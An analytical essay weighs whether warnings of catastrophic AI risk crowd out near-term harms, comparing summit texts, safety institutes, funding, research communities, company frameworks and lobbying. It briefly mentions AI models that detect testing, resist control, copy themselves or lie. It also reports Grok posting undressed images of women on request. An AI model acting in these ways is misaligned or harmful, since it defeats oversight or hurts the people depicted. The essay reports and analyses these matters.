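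The declaration from the AI *Impact* Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, no longer covered either group of risks. It does not mention disinformation, fraud, sexual images or loss of control. Its seven themes include skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", it recognises industry-led voluntary measures and says that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) describes the declaration as cautious about risks from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither.

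This time the United States signed, although the head of its delegation had said the day before that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the signature to mean that the text would not trouble AI companies. Stuart Russell was more positive, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential". On risks, Kak has the better case, because the declaration contains hardly any commitments that a signatory could break.

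### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit, and both renamed them in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the interior ministry on subjects including AI-generated child abuse images.

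When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, it dropped one near-term harm, discrimination, from its programme and added two others, fraud and sexual images. But it kept working on loss of control, and two months later it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models can copy themselves.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The Commerce Department told it to work with companies on voluntary standards and to look for "demonstrable" risks, giving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as examples. The examples did not include misaligned systems, scams or deepfakes. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the department to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risk. The administration wanted them removed because it associated the subject with censorship,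 not because it feared extinction.

### The scientists' lists

Governments also commission or host expert reviews, and these have covered both groups of risks. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by more than 90 experts, dealt with fake content, manipulation of public opinion and loss of control. It also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems, so it dropped the separate sections on those four subjects. It kept sections on criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation and loss of control, and added one on human autonomy.

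The other document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists research priorities that scientists, companies and officials from 13 countries discussed in Singapore in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann led the writing with Oskar Galeev. The 2025 version had three parts: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling them after release. The new one adds societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. That addition is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

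The 2026 version sorts its priorities into seven policy areas that include both groups of risks. One area covers child safety and "nudification" (using AI to undress people in photographs), and another covers loss of control. The science on abuse images is fairly mature, but the field lacks common standards and companies that adopt them. For loss of control, researchers still need tests that work on a model that can detect when it is being tested. A government could therefore spend its research money mainly on control and focus its regulatory effort mainly on images without neglecting either.

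The paper has no separate area for political disinformation or scams. This may be because it covers only technical research, and much of the remedy for scams lies with banks and the police.

### Newspapers in Sweden

Officials also respond to what newspapers print, and a 2024 study offers some evidence on whether long-term fears came to dominate the Swedish press. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers opinion pieces about AI in leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. It sorts the 74 pieces that were really about AI by whether the main argument concerned a concrete present risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk.

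| Main argument | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Short-term risk | 31 |
| Long-term risk | 11 |
| No risk | 32 |

The number of pieces rose sharply after ChatGPT came out. Pieces on short-term risk increased the most and those on long-term risk increased more slowly, even though the two open letters appeared in this period. Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces but none of the eleven on long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of those eleven.

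Short-term pieces kept growing in number, which is not what we would expect if talk of extinction had pushed present harms off the opinion pages. But the sample is small, and the study does not report how often two readers would put the same piece in the same category. Like Grunewald's search figures, it also lacks a comparison without the talk of extinction. One of the researchers had co-written a piece in the sample, under a headline saying that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, though her colleagues classified that piece.

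### Who lost attention to whom

Near-term harms get more attention from state committees and in federal documents, where officials mostly deal with services, consumers and existing crimes. Autonomous-system risks got their largest share of attention at the first two summits, which governments had called to discuss the most advanced models. They are also an established part of the British institute's work. The expert reviews cover both. Campaigners can therefore find evidence that either group of risks is neglected, depending on where they look.

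The distraction hypothesis is true only if near-term harms lost attention *because* autonomous-system risks gained it. The summits do not fit this pattern, since economic growth and access to AI had replaced both kinds of risk in the text by New Delhi. The American institute does not fit either. The closest matches are the British institute, which dropped bias as a subject when it turned to security, and the 2026 expert review, which dropped several subjects to concentrate on advanced systems. In both cases, discrimination, privacy and similar concerns lost attention, while sexual images and fraud kept their place or were added. People who work on algorithmic bias therefore have better grounds to complain of distraction than people who work on deepfakes.

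Hung and colleagues pooled six years of documents, so the federal counts don't show whether mentions of fraud fell when mentions of misaligned goals rose. Counting the same documents year by year would show this, but with only 38 documents on misaligned goals, there would be about six a year to compare.

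## How money, researchers and companies shape the agenda

Document counts show which risks officials wrote about, but not who brought those risks to their attention. Researchers, campaigners and lobbyists do much of that work, and they need funding to do it. Tracking funding is also a good way to check the distraction hypothesis, because a donor can't spend the same dollar on both groups of risks.

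### Two very unequal budgets

The largest funder of work on the risks of advanced AI is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety, AI security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

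The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists the other donors. Many of its numbers are best guesses, and it may count some money twice because funders give through one another. The table shows the five largest donors, using Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 instead of the bulletin's $400 million.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $1 billion |
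| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Total | $476 million | $1.73 billion |

Some of this money goes to other dangers. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

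The most prominent effort on near-term harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year pledge that averages $100 million a year, about a seventeenth of what the five safety funders expect to give in 2026. The coalition has no comparable total for 2025 because it launched that October. It aimed to reduce the influence of AI's wealthy developers, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025).

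The pledge covers the foundations' own grants as well as a shared fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the shared fund's first awards, which gave 12 organisations a total of $8 million in May 2026. The fund set aside another $10 million for an open call. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology got $500,000 each. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was 20 times the size of the 12 awards combined.

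Even the $100 million a year overstates what goes to deception, misinformation and harassment. Humanity AI's priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and none of its first grant descriptions mentions fraud or deepfakes. But work against fraud depends less on charity than alignment research does, because banks lose money to fraud and pay for their own defences, and the police already have fraud units.

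### Do donors ever choose between the two?

In 2018 Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compared the budgets for immediate and longer-term AI safety to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She argued in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* that people who gave to work on advanced AI would be unlikely to fund safety work that didn't apply to it, so their gifts took nothing from work on present problems.

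Her argument still applies to the largest donors. Coefficient Giving also funds biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare, so money it withheld from AI safety would more likely go to malaria nets than to research on deepfakes. Humanity AI's members have long funded civil rights, education and the arts. Their 2025 pledge was also larger than the one American philanthropies made in 2023 to address present harms, though the annual amount may not have grown.

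The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest exception, because it could move money between model safety and the protection of young people within one programme. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) also announces $50 million for 163 community groups, after a first fund of the same size in 2025, but these groups are exploring how AI can help with social services, the arts and local journalism, rather than how to protect people from it.

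Some organisations have also worked on both near-term harms and autonomous-system risks without a donor telling them to choose between the two. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

Krakovna wrote that she would be happy if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence. Some people in her field now take a different view. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. Humanity AI has given the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to train and connect journalists on the same subject.

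Funding for one side can grow without shrinking the other's and still affect the agenda. A congressional aide who wants a briefing on AI will find more people available from the better-funded side. Coefficient Giving, for example, has recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. This kind of crowding out seems to me more plausible than donors switching causes, but it is harder to measure.

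### Safety money that depends on AI companies

Much of the new money comes from the industry whose risks it is meant to reduce. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming both Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the world's largest charities.

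Stan points out that relying on donors with money in AI ties independent scrutiny of AI companies to those companies' share prices. Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, relies on a large grant from Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz funds. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are heavily exposed to AI.

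A hypothetical donor who owns $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5 per cent of their value each year would give $500 million. If the shares fell by 80 per cent, that would drop to $100 million. A law that slowed the companies down might have a similar effect, so a safety group that campaigned for the law could lose much of its income if it passed. One of Chen's commenters thought this might not matter, because safety money would be less valuable if AI stalled. That is more reassuring for a crash than for a law that needs people to monitor it.

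### Public institutes

Public money doesn't carry this conflict of interest, but there is far less of it. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, according to the science and technology department, DSIT. In October 2026, after the summer's break-ins, the government promised it another £120 million, equal to two years of its planned budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Judging by HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the increase was part of a package mainly about spreading AI's benefits and helping British AI firms grow.

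The American centre has a much smaller budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, puts its latest allocation at $10 million. The British budget for 2025/26 is roughly nine times that. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* proposes raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, but describes the purpose as speeding up innovation and American dominance. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

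Neither budget goes entirely to one group of risks. The British institute (AISI), for example, studies criminal misuse as well as loss of control. Some of its funding is private. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of AISI's £27 million fund for alignment research, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contribute.

### Two research communities

Safety and ethics research produce similar numbers of conference papers, despite the gap in funding. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, first by keyword and then with a language model. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. The sample leaves out preprints and companies' technical reports, where much safety research appears, so the safety field is probably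 larger than these counts suggest.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, using the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random from among themselves, about half of their links would have done so:

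0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.50

Safety and ethics authors were also further apart in the co-authorship network than expected by chance. A path of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random.

The division is real but less complete than Roytburg and Miller suggest. Just over half of the repeat authors had worked on both subjects, and the 83.1 per cent appears to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few well-connected people hold the fields together, because the top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of that concentration reflects the overall structure of the co-author network. Most specialists work with people who share their specialty, and the study doesn't compare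 these fields with another neighbouring pair.

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence. But a safety researcher may read and cite work on bias without ever writing a paper with bias researchers, so the study leaves open how much the two communities learn from each other.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, which are standard subjects in AI ethics. However, the review excluded blogs, books and preprints, where much of the debate takes place, and its search ended in September 2024.

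Work on near-term harms and work on autonomous-system risks may also compete less for researchers than for attention. Coefficient Giving is trying to recruit from mathematics departments and AI companies. It approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, 12 days after first speaking to him. If this recruiting succeeds, it is likely to draw more people away from number theory than from AI ethics.

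### What companies track

Companies make a similar choice when they write their safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find one. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025. The table compares the versions from that year.

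| Company | Persuasion or manipulation | Autonomy or self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped as a tracked category in April | Tracks self-improvement; studies autonomy and self-replication without full thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation in September | Tracks automated AI research; extended its approach to models that might resist control |
| Anthropic | No threshold | Tracks automated AI research |
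| Meta | No threshold | No threshold |
| xAI | No threshold for misuse | Covers loss of control, including tests of whether a model lies |

Attention to persuasion or model autonomy evidently didn't force a company to drop the other. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked both, and the 2025 version left persuasion to other policies. That looks as if autonomy crowded out persuasion, but the 2025 version also gave autonomy somewhat lower status. Five months later, Google DeepMind strengthened its coverage of both.

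In 2026, companies changed what they do about dangers more than which dangers they list. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff.

When a company leaves a risk to its ordinary usage rules, it mostly deals with that risk after release. For a tracked danger, staff test the model before release and are supposed to add safeguards if it crosses a threshold. For a danger covered only by usage rules, the company bans the harmful use, watches for violations and closes accounts. OpenAI closed the accounts behind the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns after the false stories had already reached newspapers and a politician.

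Usage rules fail more badly when the company's own product breaks them. xAI's rules prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, yet Grok publicly posted images that digitally undressed women when other users asked it to. A test before release could have caught this, since a tester only had to upload a photograph and make the same request.

The difference has legal consequences too. California's SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework on catastrophic risk, but not for breaking its ordinary usage rules. OpenAI has a reasonable case for treating persuasion separately, because its framework is meant for severe harms that are sudden or hard to reverse, and influence campaigns are usually neither. Still, experiments like Hackenburg and colleagues' show that researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness before release.

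### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Critics say that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that make them. A company that uses such warnings to avoid regulation would probably oppose binding rules on both catastrophic risks and near-term harms. One that uses them to shut out competitors would probably support rules, especially if they are expensive to follow. But a company that believes its own warnings would probably support rules too. A company's support for a bill is therefore evidence that it isn't trying to avoid regulation, but doesn't show whether it wants to shut out competitors or believes its warnings.

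Lobbying records are a crude test because companies disclose their total spending and the subjects they raised, but seldom what they asked for. In 2024, the year of the fight over SB 1047, Meta reported about $24 million in federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta's total covers issues from privacy to trade, but its leaders talk about extinction much less than Anthropic's do, so the figures at least show that a company can have a large presence in Washington without warning of extinction.

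Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. After the midterms, the publication Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well.

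Andreessen Horowitz gave money to opponents of the laws inspired by concern about existential risk. This makes it hard to accept Bareis and colleagues' claim that Marc Andreessen, a founder of the firm, was among the people whose ties to the vice president helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy.

The companies' positions on bills differ too much for a single motive to explain them:

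- *Anthropic* warns most insistently and endorsed SB 53, which does not fit the idea that it wants no rules. Its leaked federal draft, weaker than the FRONTIER Act, fits that idea better.
- *OpenAI* opposed SB 1047, and its president helped to fund the campaign against state rules, although its chief executive signed the extinction statement. The critics' case is stronger here.
- *Meta* opposed SB 1047 while supporting the Take It Down Act, so it accepted a near-term rule and resisted a catastrophic one. The distraction hypothesis would lead one to expect the reverse.
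- *xAI* comes closest to what the critics describe. Its owner, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047 and now says AI is very dangerous, while the company is asking a federal court to block Minnesota's law against AI-made nudes.

### The smokescreen charge

The journalist Judd Legum mentions the xAI lawsuit in his September 2026 newsletter *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026). He was responding to Amodei's call to slow down, which Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed. Legum calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models. He also notes that the call came as Chinese companies were offering similar abilities for a fraction of the price and the American companies were preparing to sell shares.

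Legum quotes the investor Roger McNamee, who thinks the companies are panicking and want the government to ban competing open-source products in the name of safety. This claim can be tested against specific proposals, and neither Amodei's three steps nor the main duties in the FRONTIER Act include such a ban. Safety rules could still be harder on companies that publish their models, so the final text of any law is worth checking for this.

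The share sales are weaker evidence than they first appear, because Altman called off OpenAI's 2026 listing, citing everything happening with AI safety. If he meant the warnings to help sell shares, they backfired. Legum's point about Anthropic's conduct is stronger, because a company that wants everyone to slow down could start by showing what it has delayed. Amodei would answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful competitors. That may be true, but a company with no intention of stopping would say the same thing.

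Two months later, people who take catastrophic risk very seriously made much the same complaint. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers, who numbered more than 1,000 within a week, included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

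The Center for AI Safety had also organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. If the fear of extinction were mainly marketing for AI companies, its best-known promoters would be unlikely to have used it against Anthropic just before the company sold shares. Some people who promote this fear are outside the companies' control, including some whose field depends on AI wealth. Anthropic still went public, and by 26 November Chen could mention the listing in passing.

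However, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. A safety researcher could sign because Anthropic was moving too fast, and an accelerationist because it was asking the government to slow everyone else. Their agreement about Anthropic's conduct is useful evidence that the distrust goes beyond one camp, but safety researchers and accelerationists would give a legislator opposite advice about what to do.
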